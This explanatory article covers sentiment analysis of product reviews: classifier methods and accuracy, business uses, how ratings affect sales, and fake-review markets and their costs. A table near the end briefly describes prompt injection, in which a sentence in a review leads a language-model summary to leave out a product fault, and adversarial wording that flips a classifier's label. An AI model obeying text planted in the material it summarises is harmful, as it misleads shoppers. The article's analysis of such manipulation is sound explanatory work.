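# Sentiment analysis of product reviews: why businesses use it and how it can be manipulated

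## How does a program read opinion in a review?

Sentiment analysis, or opinion mining, is the automatic extraction of opinion from text. In its simplest form, it labels a text as positive, negative or neutral about its subject. Companies use it on product reviews, survey answers and social media posts because customers write far more of these than staff could read. Krugmann and Hartmann count it among the most common uses of automated text analysis in marketing. A program called a sentiment classifier takes a text and returns a label, usually with a probability. Researchers built much of the field on online reviews in the early 2000s, and reviews remain a standard test for new methods. Anyone can write a review, including people who gain from changing the result, such as a seller who wants more praise or a rival who wants less of it. How much they can change the result depends a good deal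 on how the classifier normally gets from words to a label.

A hypothetical electric kettle has 400 reviews on a shopping site: 240 with five stars, 80 with four, 40 with three and 40 with one. Its mean rating is 4.2 stars. One of the one-star reviews reads, "Sturdy kettle, but the lid leaks. Disappointing."

A program can work on that review at three levels. At document level it gives the whole review a single label. At sentence level it labels each sentence. At aspect level it looks for the product features the reviewer has an opinion on, called aspects (here the build and the lid), and labels each one separately. Microsoft, which sells all three as a cloud service, documents how it derives the document label from the sentence labels. Positive and neutral sentences together make a positive document, negative and neutral ones make a negative document, and a document with at least one positive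 and one negative sentence is labelled "mixed". Under this rule, one sentence can decide the label of the whole review. "Disappointing." is plainly negative, but the sentence before it contains praise and a complaint, and the service has no "mixed" label for a single sentence. The review is therefore mixed if that sentence is labelled positive, and negative if it is labelled negative.

### Counting words

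The simplest method uses a list of positive words and a list of negative ones. The program counts the words in the review that appear on each list and chooses the label with more matches. A general-purpose list would probably contain "sturdy" and "disappointing" but might well lack "leaks", so a kettle review that used all three words would tie, with one positive match and one negative.

A program can judge a review by counting its positive and negative words, but the counts often tie. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two computer science graduate students to list words that signal a good or bad film review, then tested the lists on 1,400 reviews, half of them positive. The lists classified 58% and 64% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The student with the shorter list had picked words like "dazzling" and "hideous", which are good indicators but so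 rare that 75% of the reviews ended in a tie. A third list, which the researchers compiled after looking at word counts in the data, reached 69%. It included "still" and the question mark, which few people would have thought of. The question mark helps because it appears in complaints like "What was the director thinking?"

Word lists stayed popular in marketing for years afterwards because they are cheap and anyone can see why a text got its score. But *More than a Feeling* (2023), a meta-analysis by Hartmann and colleagues of 272 datasets with 12 million labelled texts, found that the best models at the time were over 20 percentage points more accurate than widely used lists.

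### Learning from stars

Alternatively, a program can learn which words signal opinion from texts that are already labelled. Labelling normally takes the most work, because somebody must read and judge every text, but reviewers label their own texts when they choose a star rating. Pang and colleagues chose film reviews partly because a script could extract each rating and convert it into a label, with no hand-labelling. This is why Amazon, Yelp and film reviews have long been used as training material. Researchers commonly count one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive, and discard three-star reviews. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) follows the same rule.

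Of the three learning methods in the 2002 experiment, the one that its authors called maximum entropy is better known today as logistic regression, and it is simple enough to work by hand. Training gives each word a weight, adjusted until the weights make the known labels as probable as possible. To classify a new review, the program adds up the weights of the words it contains and converts the sum s into a probability:

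P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose that training on reviews of household goods produced a weight of +1.2 for "sturdy", −1.9 for "leaks", −1.6 for "disappointing", and roughly zero for every other word in the kettle review. The sum is 1.2 − 1.9 − 1.6 = −2.3, so P(positive) = 1/(1 + e^2.3), or about 0.09, and the label is negative. "Leaks" now counts because buyers who wrote it tended to give few stars.

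The same weights allow a rough split by aspect. The build, with +1.2, gets a probability of 0.77, and the lid, with −1.9, gets 0.13. "Disappointing" applies to the kettle as a whole. This split is more useful to a manufacturer than the single probability of 0.09, because it shows that the lid needs fixing and the build does not. The example skips the difficult step of finding the aspects and working out which words describe each one.

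Trained classifiers were much more accurate than the students' lists. Pang and colleagues got their best result, 82.9% accuracy, with a support vector machine (a method that looks for the widest gap between the two groups of texts) that used only the presence or absence of single words. Counting how often each word occurred lowered accuracy to 72.8%, and using pairs of words did not help.

But a sum doesn't account for word order. "Sturdy kettle, no leaks. Not disappointing." contains the same three weighted words and, if "no" and "not" carry little weight, gets the same −2.3. The standard fix in 2002 was to tag every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "disappointing" after "not" became a separate item with its own weight. Removing the tags hardly changed the accuracy. The researchers were more concerned about errors caused by what they called "thwarted expectations",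 where a reviewer praises the plot, the cast and the lead's effort for several lines and then says that the film fails, so nearly every word counts toward the wrong rating.

Star ratings are also imperfect labels because they only roughly match the text, which often doesn't show whether the reviewer gave four stars or five. Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026), in *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, had GPT-4 predict the star ratings of 28,900 product reviews from their text. It missed the exact rating in 37% of cases but was off by two or more stars in only about 5%, and one-star reviews were among the harder ones. The errors were partly due to the reviews themselves. In an experiment with 1,063 participants, the texts that GPT-4 misjudged also tended to mislead human readers about the author's rating. Models trained for the task still make many errors. *A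 Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT picked the correct Yelp rating out of five 52.4% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a model trained for the task.

### Models that take in the whole sentence

A transformer is a neural network that computes a representation of each word from the words around it, so it represents "leaks" differently after "no" than after "lid". Its makers first train it on a large body of ordinary text, for instance by hiding words and having the network predict them. Someone else can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a modest number of labelled reviews. SiEBERT, for example, is a free fine-tuned model for English that returns only "positive" or "negative". *New Release* (Hartmann, 2021) advertised it to social media researchers as usable with two lines of code.

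The general training does most of the work. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, fine-tuned a Nepali transformer to sort sentences from tweets as positive, negative or neutral. With only 224 labelled sentences it scored 0.833, against 0.766 for the best word-count model trained on all 2,235. (The score is macro-F1, which combines how many of the texts given a label deserve it with how many of the deserving texts get it, averaged over the labels; 1 is perfect.)

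A large language model can classify reviews without even the 224 sentences. It is a program trained on large amounts of text that can write, classify and summarise text on request, so one can ask it whether a review is positive. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of 38 models that received no training for the tasks, shows one way to do this. The request lists the possible labels as lettered options, and the program chooses the letter that the model rates most likely to come next. The answer is therefore a probability, much like the kettle's 0.09, though nobody can list the weights that led to it. The same models also summarise whole sets of reviews, and an error in a summary is harder to spot than a wrong label.

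### How accurate they are in 2026

The best models have little room left to improve at telling positive English reviews from negative ones. The top model in Aarab's benchmark, with 8 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.96 on Amazon reviews and 0.98 on Yelp, and *BTZSC* describes the standard sentiment sets as "close to saturated". Some scores may be inflated, because the test reviews are public and some models may have been trained on them. Small models can still do badly. One with 3 billion parameters scored 0.51 on the Amazon reviews, about what guessing would give, while another of similar size scored 0.94, so a firm that picks a small model for speed has to test it.

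Programs are almost as accurate in other widely spoken languages as in English. Rajiv and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a one-word verdict on 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews, and each model was right on 95% to 97% of them.

These figures somewhat overstate the technology's accuracy, because the tests leave out the reviews that are hard to classify. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, kept neutral reviews in a test on 1,274 Turkish shop reviews. A fine-tuned transformer classified 83.7% correctly, logistic regression, an older method, 79.6%, and the best prompted model that answered every item 77.3%. One of the neutral reviews advises buyers to order a size up because the garment is tight, and calls the quality middling. Two annotators labelled it neutral, but without examples of their labels, a model has no way to determine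 which reviews they would count as neutral. The fine-tuned transformer recognised 61% of the neutral reviews and the best prompted model 31%. When the researchers excluded the neutral reviews, both models classified about 90% correctly.

Those prompted models were fairly small and free for anyone to download, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems. On the Nepali tweets, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.896 with three labels, slightly above the best fine-tuned model's 0.877, though the difference could be chance. It led clearly on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, by 0.838 to 0.734, because the fine-tuned models had seen very few extreme examples. For emotions such as anger or joy, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that the leading prompted systems scored between zero and about two points below models fine-tuned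 on the same kind of text. These results make it hard to argue that a business needs its own trained model just to count positive and negative reviews. Some labelled examples still seem worth having if the business defines its own categories.

The wording of the request, or prompt, matters too. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model and a Gemini model scored between 85% and 95% on English film-review sentences with two possible labels, and between 50% and 72% on German tweets with three. The GPT model's score on the tweets ranged from 50% to 72% depending on the prompt, and was highest when the prompt included a few worked examples.

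Programs are weakest at identifying opinions about particular aspects of a product. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested models from four companies on 1,000 artificial course reviews. The models had to identify the aspects each review mentioned and the sentiment toward each one. Their F1 for finding the aspects was 0.24 to 0.27. When they found the right aspect, they got the sentiment right 63% to 66% of the time. The benchmark required a strict output format and the reviews were artificial, so a shop that only wants to know whether a review mentions the lid should get better results. Still, a chart of opinion by product feature is much less trustworthy than an overall share of positive reviews.

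### Honest errors

Mixed opinions are the most important source of error for product reviews, because customers who are happy overall often mention a fault. In the French test, each of the three language models misread only 2 of the 250 negative reviews, but between 14 and 21 of the 250 positive ones. Depending on the model, 67% to 79% of the misread positive reviews contained a word like "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately).

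Politeness causes the opposite mistake. An older type of transformer classified 39 of the 250 negative Japanese reviews as positive, and nearly all of the 39 softened the complaint with a kind remark, such as "the design is good, but". The large language models got more than 80% of those reviews right.

Sarcasm and complicated negation still cause errors, though less often than their reputation suggests. Messerschmidt (2026) lists sarcasm and double negation among the constructions that lead people and language models to classify film reviews differently. In the Nepali test, errors that swapped positive and negative were rare (0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5) and often came from sarcasm. One tweet offered Children's Day greetings to a prime minister whom its author blamed for the deaths of girls who never got justice. Both human annotators marked it negative, but the fine-tuned model relied on the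 words of greeting and marked it positive every time the researchers retrained it.

Dialect and smaller languages cause problems that a user may never notice. *Assessing the accuracy of sentiment analysis of social media posts*, a study of small and medium-sized firms in southern Germany, lists regional dialect, colloquial language and trade jargon as features of what their customers write. A classifier trained on standard prose will have had few examples of these. In Nepali, the default settings of three models strip out about 45% of the vowel signs and similar marks before the text reaches the network. Correcting this raised one model's score from 0.793 to 0.877 but lowered another's by almost 0.1, because that model had been trained on text without the marks.

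People also disagree, which limits what any accuracy figure can mean. The two annotators of the Nepali tweets chose from three labels and agreed on only 65.5% of the sentences, although they gave opposite labels to just 2.4%. Almost all their disagreements were over whether a sentence was neutral or mildly positive or negative. Baral and colleagues kept only the sentences on which the two agreed, so the scores near 0.9 apply to the easier part of the data.

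These errors can all happen without anyone intending them, but someone can also try to cause them with adversarial examples. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks* (Vázquez-Hernández, Morales-Rosales and colleagues, 2024) describes these as inputs altered to fool a model without changing how a human reader understands them.

### From labels to a dashboard

A manager seldom sees the label on a single review. The software counts labels and displays shares, perhaps by week or by product. If it takes its labels from the stars, the kettle's page looks like this:

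| Stars | Reviews | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | positive | 60% |
| 4 | 80 | positive | 20% |
| 3 | 40 | neutral | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | negative | 0% |
| 1 | 40 | negative | 10% |

The headline figure is 80% positive and 10% negative. Some dashboards subtract one from the other and show a "net sentiment" of +70.

Many texts, such as emails and social media posts, come without stars, so the shares of positive and negative opinion depend on the classifier alone. Its errors cancel out only if it mislabels about as many positive texts as negative ones, and a popular product usually has far more positive texts to mislabel. Suppose the kettle's reviews were in French and GPT-5.4 labelled them with the error rates from the test above, 8.4% on positive reviews and 0.8% on negative ones. Excluding the 40 three-star reviews, about 27 of the 320 positive reviews would be labelled negative,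 and practically all of the 40 negative ones would be labelled correctly. The dashboard would show 67 unhappy customers out of 360 (about 19%) instead of 40 (11%), overstating the complaints by two thirds even though the classifier was right on 92% of the reviews.

Despite the bias, a real rise in complaints will still appear as a rise. Comparisons between two products, or between the French and Japanese markets, are less reliable if the error rates differ. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the bias or these differences. Rohde (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, calls for studies to publish the full table of which labels a classifier confused with which, and finds that this is far from common.

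### A correct label on a false review

Fake reviews can distort the results even when the classifier makes no errors. A fake review is one that does not reflect a genuine experience of the product and is meant to mislead, whether a person or a program wrote it. If the kettle's seller pays a stranger who has never used it to write that it boils fast and looks lovely, the classifier correctly labels the text positive, and the dashboard counts another happy customer.

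A different program, called a fake-review detector, assesses whether a review is genuine. It may use the same kind of model as a sentiment classifier, but accuracy at one task doesn't predict accuracy at the other. The training data also differs. Honest reviewers label their own sentiment when they choose a star rating, but people who write fake reviews have every reason not to label them as fake. A sentiment classifier can give the same 0.98 probability of being positive to a delighted buyer's review and a paid stranger's imitation, and the same 0.09 to an honest complaint about the lid and one that a competitor made up.

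## Why do businesses monitor reviews and online comments?

Companies monitor reviews to find out what is wrong with a product, and because they know that what one customer writes may affect how many others buy it. If customers write that a kettle's lid leaks, for example, the maker can learn about the fault, and so can anyone thinking of buying the kettle. How much an error in the analysis harms a company depends on the decision the company bases on it.

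### What companies do with the results

A company can find defects by counting complaints about each aspect of a product and watching for a rise. If complaints about a kettle's lid go from two a week to ten, the maker can inspect the latest batch. A false alarm wastes an inspection, but more leaking kettles reach the shops if the company misses a real defect. Video games make a good test case because developers often publicly admit failures. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 21.6 million reviews of 315 games on Steam, Valve's large PC games store. When developers acknowledged a failure, the share of positive reviews fell by 1.0 percentage points before October 2019, when Valve began asking players for reviews, and by 2.9 points afterwards. A manager could easily overlook such a small fall in an overall score. Counts by aspect would probably reveal it sooner, although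 programs have trouble sorting comments by aspect.

Ranking possible improvements takes more than a sentiment label. Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2025), in *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, describe a reviewer who complained that a new toothbrush lacked the 30-second timer of the old one. An aspect-level classifier would record a negative opinion of the timer. A professional analyst instead recorded the underlying need to know how long to spend on each step of brushing, which designers might meet with something other than a timer. Analysts typically reduce hundreds or thousands of such needs to between 80 and 120. The company then surveys customers to learn which needs matter most, because the number of complaints about a feature depends partly on who bothers to write. If the ranking is wrong, the company may spend its development budget on something few customers wanted.

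In Hungary, the share of firms that use social media to collect or answer customers' opinions and questions rose from 8.1% in 2013 to 20.5% in 2023, according to the Hungarian Central Statistical Office. Staff who answer complaints can start with the reviews that the program marks as negative, so the label of each review matters. They may never answer a complaint that it marks as positive, which is a more serious error than making them spend a minute on a happy review. Polite customers are the most likely to be missed this way, like the Japanese reviewers who praised the design before naming the fault.

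A company watching for a reputation crisis compares the number of negative posts in the past few hours or days with the usual number to decide whether to apologise, explain or withdraw a product. Overreacting draws attention to a complaint that few people had noticed, while reacting late lets the complaint spread. On Steam, a drop in a game's review score can also reduce the developer's exposure. Valve displays a 30-day score beside the lifetime score and tells developers it is less likely to feature a game whose score falls below 40%.

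Businesses can compare their reviews with rivals' because both are public, but scores often differ for reasons unrelated to quality, such as price. Luca and Reshef (2020), in *The Impact of Prices on Firm Reputation*, used daily menu prices and ratings from a large ordering platform and found that a 1% price increase lowered the average rating by 3% to 5%. A restaurant that copies a higher-rated competitor's recipes may not improve its own rating if customers mainly liked the competitor's prices. Scores from different sites are also hard to compare because each site has its own reviewers.

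Retailers can use scores to decide what to stock and which suppliers to keep. Valve's 40% rule is milder, since the game stays on sale but gets a worse place in the shop. A retailer that drops a supplier over a low score may be punishing it for another company's mistakes. Over twelve months, 84.7% of American customers reported a positive experience with independent sellers on Amazon, down from 92.1% in 2020, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Makes Bad Seller Reviews Worse*. But many sellers pay Amazon to store and ship their goods, and most of the negative feedback on them concerns Amazon's own delays, packaging or customer service. Amazon has also begun to accept star ratings of sellers without text, which makes it harder to tell who was at fault.

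### Do reviews change what people buy?

Good products tend to get good reviews and sell well, so a link between ratings and sales doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sales. To test whether they did, researchers look for cases in which a product's rating changes but the product stays the same.

Chevalier and Mayzlin (2006), in *The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales*, made use of the fact that Amazon and Barnes & Noble sold the same books online but published separate reviews. Suppose an unhappy reader posts a one-star review at Amazon only. The book is the same in both shops, so if its Amazon sales then fall relative to its Barnes & Noble sales, the review is a likely cause. More exactly, a book's sales at one site depend on its general appeal, on how well it suits that site's customers, and on the reviews there. Comparing the two sites on a single date cancels out the general appeal.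 Comparing how the gap between them changes over time also cancels out any lasting difference in taste between the two sets of customers. Neither shop published its sales, so the researchers worked with sales ranks. The quantity they tried to explain was

change over time in [ln(rank at Amazon) − ln(rank at Barnes & Noble)]

and they explained it by changes in the reviews, prices and delivery times at each site. The logarithms turn differences in rank into proportional differences, and a larger rank number means lower sales.

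Chevalier and Mayzlin's sample had 2,387 books in May 2003, and they returned to the sites that August and again in May 2004. Better reviews at one site generally went with higher relative sales there. For example, suppose a book ranks 500th at Amazon with four five-star reviews, and one of them becomes a one-star review. The comparison between sites on a single date implies that the book would drop to 601st. By their formula for converting ranks into sales, it would sell about 20 fewer copies a week, a loss of about 13%. In most of the samples, one-star reviews had a larger effect than five-star reviews. They find this plausible because an author can easily post praise of a book but can't prevent others from criticising it.

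Over the full year, however, changes in the average rating at Amazon had no significant effect. That result is hard to interpret because Amazon had meanwhile removed reviews of at least 296 of the 1,636 books still in the sample. The method also can't rule out an event that affects only one shop, such as a promotion at Amazon that brings in both extra buyers and more enthusiastic reviewers.

Yelp, a review site best known for restaurants, allowed a cleaner test because it rounded each average rating to the nearest half star. Visitors saw 3.5 stars for a restaurant with an average of 3.74 and 4 stars for one with 3.76. Two such restaurants should be about equally good, so if business jumps at the cut-off, the extra half star displayed is the likely reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

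Michael Luca of Harvard Business School studied Yelp ratings and revenue at Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009. Revenue stayed fairly flat as a restaurant's average rating rose gradually, then jumped where rounding added half a star to the displayed rating, as Mother Jones' *Good Reviews are Good for Business* describes. Luca estimated that one more star raised revenue by 5% to 9%, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). The effect came entirely from independent restaurants, as ratings made no difference to chains, whose food most customers already know.

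*Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) used the same rounding to study how often San Francisco restaurants sold out of reservations. It covered 148,000 reviews of 328 restaurants. According to *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants* (Yang, 2012), going from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance of selling out at peak dining times from 13% to 34%, and going from 3.5 to 4 raised it by another 19 percentage points. The effect was not statistically significant for restaurants that appeared in well-known guides or newspaper rankings. These figures are not directly comparable with Luca's because they measure sell-outs rather than revenue. A restaurant already nearly full on a Friday night needs only a few more bookings to sell out, and those add little to its annual revenue.

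Both rounding studies depend on owners not manipulating their average ratings near a cut-off. If owners at 3.74 regularly arranged an extra review to reach 3.76, the restaurants just above the cut-off would have pushier owners, who might fill more tables regardless of their rating.

Later research with better data confirmed the direction of the effect. In *Digitization and Pre-Purchase Information*, Reimers and Waldfogel followed daily sales ranks for 21,546 editions of books on Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites in 2018. The same book has different ratings in different countries, so they could repeat the comparison between shops. A 1% higher star rating raised sales by 0.63% on average, and by more when many people had rated the book. Going from 4.0 to 4.4 stars would mean about 6% more sales. In *Social learning and local consumption amenities*, Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022)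 found that low Yelp ratings made restaurants more likely to close, especially in neighbourhoods where many people used the site.

The largest estimate comes from online shops that deleted nearly every review with one to three stars from their own websites until the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, made them stop. In *Delete to Compete*, a study of more than 100,000 product variants, FTC economist McAlvanah (2026) estimates the effect on sales at 40% to 43% and finds it was bigger for poor products. The share of orders with a refund fell by 9% once the negative reviews were back, presumably because buyers had a better idea of what they were getting. McAlvanah warns that shops willing to delete reviews may be the ones with the most to gain from it, so other shops would probably see a smaller effect. However, the data cover only two to four months after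 the change, and the full effect may take longer to appear.

Ratings affect sales, but the size of the effect varies. It is strongest where buyers know little else about the product, as with an independent restaurant or an unfamiliar online shop. The text of reviews also has some influence. Among books with the same average rating, those with longer reviews sold relatively less at Amazon. Chevalier and Mayzlin think this is because long five-star reviews often contain reservations that shoppers notice. Companies therefore have reason to analyse the wording of reviews as well as the star ratings.

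### Why companies automate the reading

After Valve began asking players for reviews, the number posted on Steam rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000. Reading a day's reviews at half a minute each would take 73 people working eight hours. A single manufacturer gets far fewer, but it may have hundreds of products on a dozen sites, and a warning about a faulty lid is much more useful on the day it appears than in a quarterly report. A company that sells in France and Japan would also need staff who read both languages, but one language model can label the reviews from both countries.

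Human readers also miss customer needs. Timoshenko and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which each analyst found, on average, only 54% of the needs that the group identified. In their own tests, professionals judged descriptions of needs without knowing whether a person or a program had written them. A language model with 13 billion parameters, which a market research firm had fine-tuned on past studies, did at least as well as the firm's analysts. The same model without fine-tuning did considerably worse. The result suggests that companies with good training examples can now automate part of the interpretation of opinions as well as the counting.

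In 2025, 11.8% of enterprises in the European Union used AI to analyse written language, 4.9 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). This was the most common and fastest-growing use of AI. The category covers more than customer opinion, so the share of enterprises that use AI to analyse reviews must be smaller.

### Whose opinions are missing

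Most customers never write a review, and those who do are not a random sample. People are more likely to write when a product was much better or much worse than they expected. Customers also choose what to buy, so most readers of a crime novel, for example, are people who like crime novels. This partly explains why the typical rating in Chevalier and Mayzlin's data was five stars.

A small difference in how willing buyers are to write reviews can skew the results considerably. Suppose that one in five of the kettle's unhappy buyers writes a review, but only one in ten of the others does. The 40 one-star reviews then come from 200 unhappy buyers, and the remaining 360 reviews come from 3,600 others. The dashboard shows 10% negative reviews, but only about 5% of buyers are unhappy. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't correct this, because the data doesn't include the opinions of buyers who wrote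 nothing.

Some companies ask every customer for a review, which brings in more moderate opinions but creates other problems. Hotels that joined a TripAdvisor programme for soliciting reviews received 34.3% more of them, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars, according to a 2025 study that Chen and colleagues cite. The higher rating presumably did not reflect any improvement in the hotels. Guests also wrote 15.5% fewer unprompted reviews, and the content became less specific, so a hotel would learn less about what to fix.

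Steam shows how such a request can weaken a warning system. The prompt appears after about three hours of play, and many people who dislike a game stop before then. Chen and colleagues studied reviews from players just past that point. They measured how often a label with fixed cut-offs, like the ones Steam displays, responded when reviews from the first two hours of play became more negative. The label responded to 42% of these downturns before Steam introduced the prompt and 12% afterwards. Among players just short of three hours, the rate changed much less. Most of the information was still in the reviews, but the scores had moved closer to 100%, where the same change in opinion produces a smaller change in the percentage. A company that sets an alarm at a fixed score should therefore reset it after it starts asking for reviews.

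Platforms also decide which reviews an outsider can see and collect. Companies often scrape reviews, which means copying them from web pages with a program, or buy them from someone who has. Amazon's measures against unauthorised scraping have blocked some real shoppers. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) reports that people whom Amazon mistook for bots could see only eight reviews per product and couldn't sort or filter them. One of them, Fred Hall, was comparing dehumidifiers in July 2026 and says he uses no automation tools. Amazon restored his access after an appeal that took several days. The company calls such cases isolated and won't say how many there have been or what triggers the block. It has also won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping tool, but hasn't said whether the two matters are connected.

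Eight reviews are not enough to judge a product. A shopper who saw eight of the kettle's 400 reviews at random would have a 43% chance of seeing no one-star reviews. A business that depends on copied reviews has the same problem whenever a platform stops it from copying them all, and it may not notice that its sample has shrunk or changed.

### From influence to manipulation

Someone may profit from changing a review score if the score affects how people spend money, the change costs less than it is worth to that person, and they are unlikely enough to get caught. The sales studies support the first condition well. Luca estimates that half a star would be worth roughly $25,000 to $45,000 a year to an independent restaurant with $1 million in revenue.

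The number of reviews needed to gain half a star depends mostly on how many a product already has. On a site that rounds to half stars, the kettle's average of 4.2 would appear as 4, and its seller would need 27 fake five-star reviews to lift the average past 4.25 so that it appeared as 4.5. If the kettle had only 40 reviews in the same proportions, three would be enough. This is consistent with Anderson's judgment in 2012 that manipulation on Yelp was under control because restaurants had too many genuine reviews for fake ones to drown out. He added that customers misled by fake reviews would post bad reviews of their own. Both points are weaker for a new product with a handful of reviews, and language models have since made convincing text much cheaper to produce.

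A business can also profit by damaging a competitor. Reimers and Waldfogel found that ratings benefit readers almost entirely by steering them from worse books to better ones, rather than by getting them to buy more. A seller with a better rating therefore gains sales largely by taking them from other sellers. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, simulated the effect of fake reviews on Amazon and concluded that these reviews shift sales from honest to dishonest sellers.

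There is some evidence that firms use fake reviews to attack rivals. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, analysed more than 13 million reviews of businesses on the site Trustpilot from 2023 and 2024. They compared verified reviews, which the site had linked to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones in the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model releases. In the week after these events, the unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to the verified ones, and the model releases accounted for most of the change. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using the models against competitors. But they couldn't observe who wrote the reviews, and they point out that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism, which would leave the criticism more visible.

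The argument is weakest where nobody acts on the score. Luca found no effect for chains, so a chain restaurant has little reason to buy higher ratings. Likewise, if a company tracks its reviews but never changes anything in response, nobody gains by distorting its figures. The figures can still be wrong, because sellers who post fake reviews to impress shoppers also add them to the data that other companies collect. The kettle's rival might redesign its own lid after reading praise that the kettle's seller bought to attract shoppers.

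## Who pays for fake reviews, and how common are they?

Someone who wants to change what the kettle's reviews appear to show can do it in four ways, and each acts on something different.

| Manipulation | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False opinion | The data. The sentiment classifier labels the review correctly, but nobody holds the opinion. | A stranger who has never used the kettle praises it for money. |
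| Text that escapes detection | The fake-review detector, which takes a fake review for a genuine one. | The stranger's praise looks so much like a real buyer's that the site publishes it. |
| Misread wording | The sentiment classifier, which gives the text the wrong label. | A few altered words turn the label of a complaint about the lid from negative to positive, though any shopper would still see a complaint. |
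| Prompt injection | A language model, which treats part of the review as an instruction. | A sentence in a review leads the site's summary to leave out the leaking lid. |

Fake reviews are the form of manipulation with the strongest evidence of everyday use, because sellers advertise for them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) found about 23 Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited fake reviewers on a typical day in 2020. Each group averaged 568 new requests a day, for a total of around 13,000, though some sellers posted the same request in several groups. Most of these reviews have to escape detection, since a seller gains nothing from praise that Amazon deletes before anyone sees it.

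Counts of fake reviews don't show how many contain prompt injections or wording that programs misread, so we don't know that either is rare. But these tactics mislead only programs, while false praise works on shoppers too, so they should become more attractive as more people read a summary instead of the reviews.

### Sellers, rivals, extortionists and brokers

Most fake reviews are positive, according to Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), a study for the UK government. The typical buyer is therefore a business promoting itself. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes buyers ranging from overseas Amazon sellers of cheap goods to Canadian professional practices that reportedly paid for Google reviews. Some buyers recruit reviewers directly on Facebook, offering free products or a commission. Others use review brokers,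 including specialised websites that coordinate many people or bots.

When a broker uses the same pool of reviewers for several clients, unrelated businesses end up with many of the same reviewers. infoDOCKET's *Black market in Google reviews means you can't believe everything you read* (2021) quotes an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC into the reviewers of a pizzeria in downtown Toronto. Of the 71 reviewers, 50 had also reviewed the same lawn care company, and 20 had reviewed the same wig shop in Vaughan, Ontario. Two of the accounts had also praised a tutoring club in Delaware and a counselling centre in Michigan.

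Fake praise also puts pressure on honest sellers. Osborne argues that they have no real recourse when a competitor buys reviews, which tempts them to do the same. Sellers who resist may still suffer from shoppers' distrust. Shoppers in a survey described by UCLA Anderson Review were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, although plenty of good sellers have high ratings and a high rating is a poor sign of manipulation.

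Rivals who post fake reviews to do harm are harder to count. In a poll reported by RetailWire, 79% of business owners said someone had targeted them with fake reviews, and 70% believed their competitors used fake praise. An owner usually can't tell whether an angry stranger was ever a customer, so these figures are a better measure of suspicion than of actual attacks. The rise in negative unverified reviews on Trustpilot after new AI models came out is better evidence, though still indirect.

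Extortionists, who have no stake in the product, post fake one-star reviews of a business and demand payment to remove them. The problem is serious enough that Google has changed its systems to look for it, according to *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). When a business suddenly receives a wave of spam reviews, Google removes them, pauses new reviews and puts up a notice explaining the pause. Honest customers can't post during the pause either, so an attack still does the business some harm.

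Platforms have mixed incentives. Amazon earns a commission on sales that fake positive reviews bring in, but it is harmed if shoppers stop trusting its ratings. Osborne asks whether platforms have a financial reason to tolerate fake reviews. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating that question about Amazon but has made no finding.

### What one fake review costs

In 2020, a fake reviewer on Amazon usually bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. About 15% of the products in He and colleagues' data also came with a cash payment, averaging $6.24. Many reviewers never used the product or even opened the box, but their reviews still carried the "verified purchase" mark because they had bought it.

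Suppose the kettle sells for $30 and costs $12 to make. The seller refunds the $30 and also covers sales tax (6.56% on average in the United States) and PayPal's fee (2.9%), for a total of $32.84. Amazon keeps an 8% commission and pays the seller $27.60. The seller loses $5.24 in cash and a $12 kettle, so the review costs about $17. A genuine sale earns the seller $15.60, so the fake review pays for itself if it brings in 1.1 extra sales.

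He and colleagues put this in general form. Let m be the seller's margin, meaning the share of the price left after production costs, and let t, f and c be the rates of sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. If the seller pays no extra cash,

extra sales needed per fake review = (1 − m + t + f + c) / (m − c)

The number of extra sales needed to cover a fake review depends only on the margin and the fees, not on the price itself. In their example, two products both sell for $25, but one costs $15 to make and the other $20. The $15 product needs 2.4 extra sales to cover a fake review, and the $20 product needs 8.1. Fake reviews are therefore the best deal for sellers of cheaply made goods, though this calculation ignores the risk of punishment.

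Raising the kettle's displayed rating from 4 to 4.5 stars would take 27 five-star reviews, which would cost about $465 at roughly $17 each. If the kettle had only 40 reviews, it would need three more, which would cost about $52.

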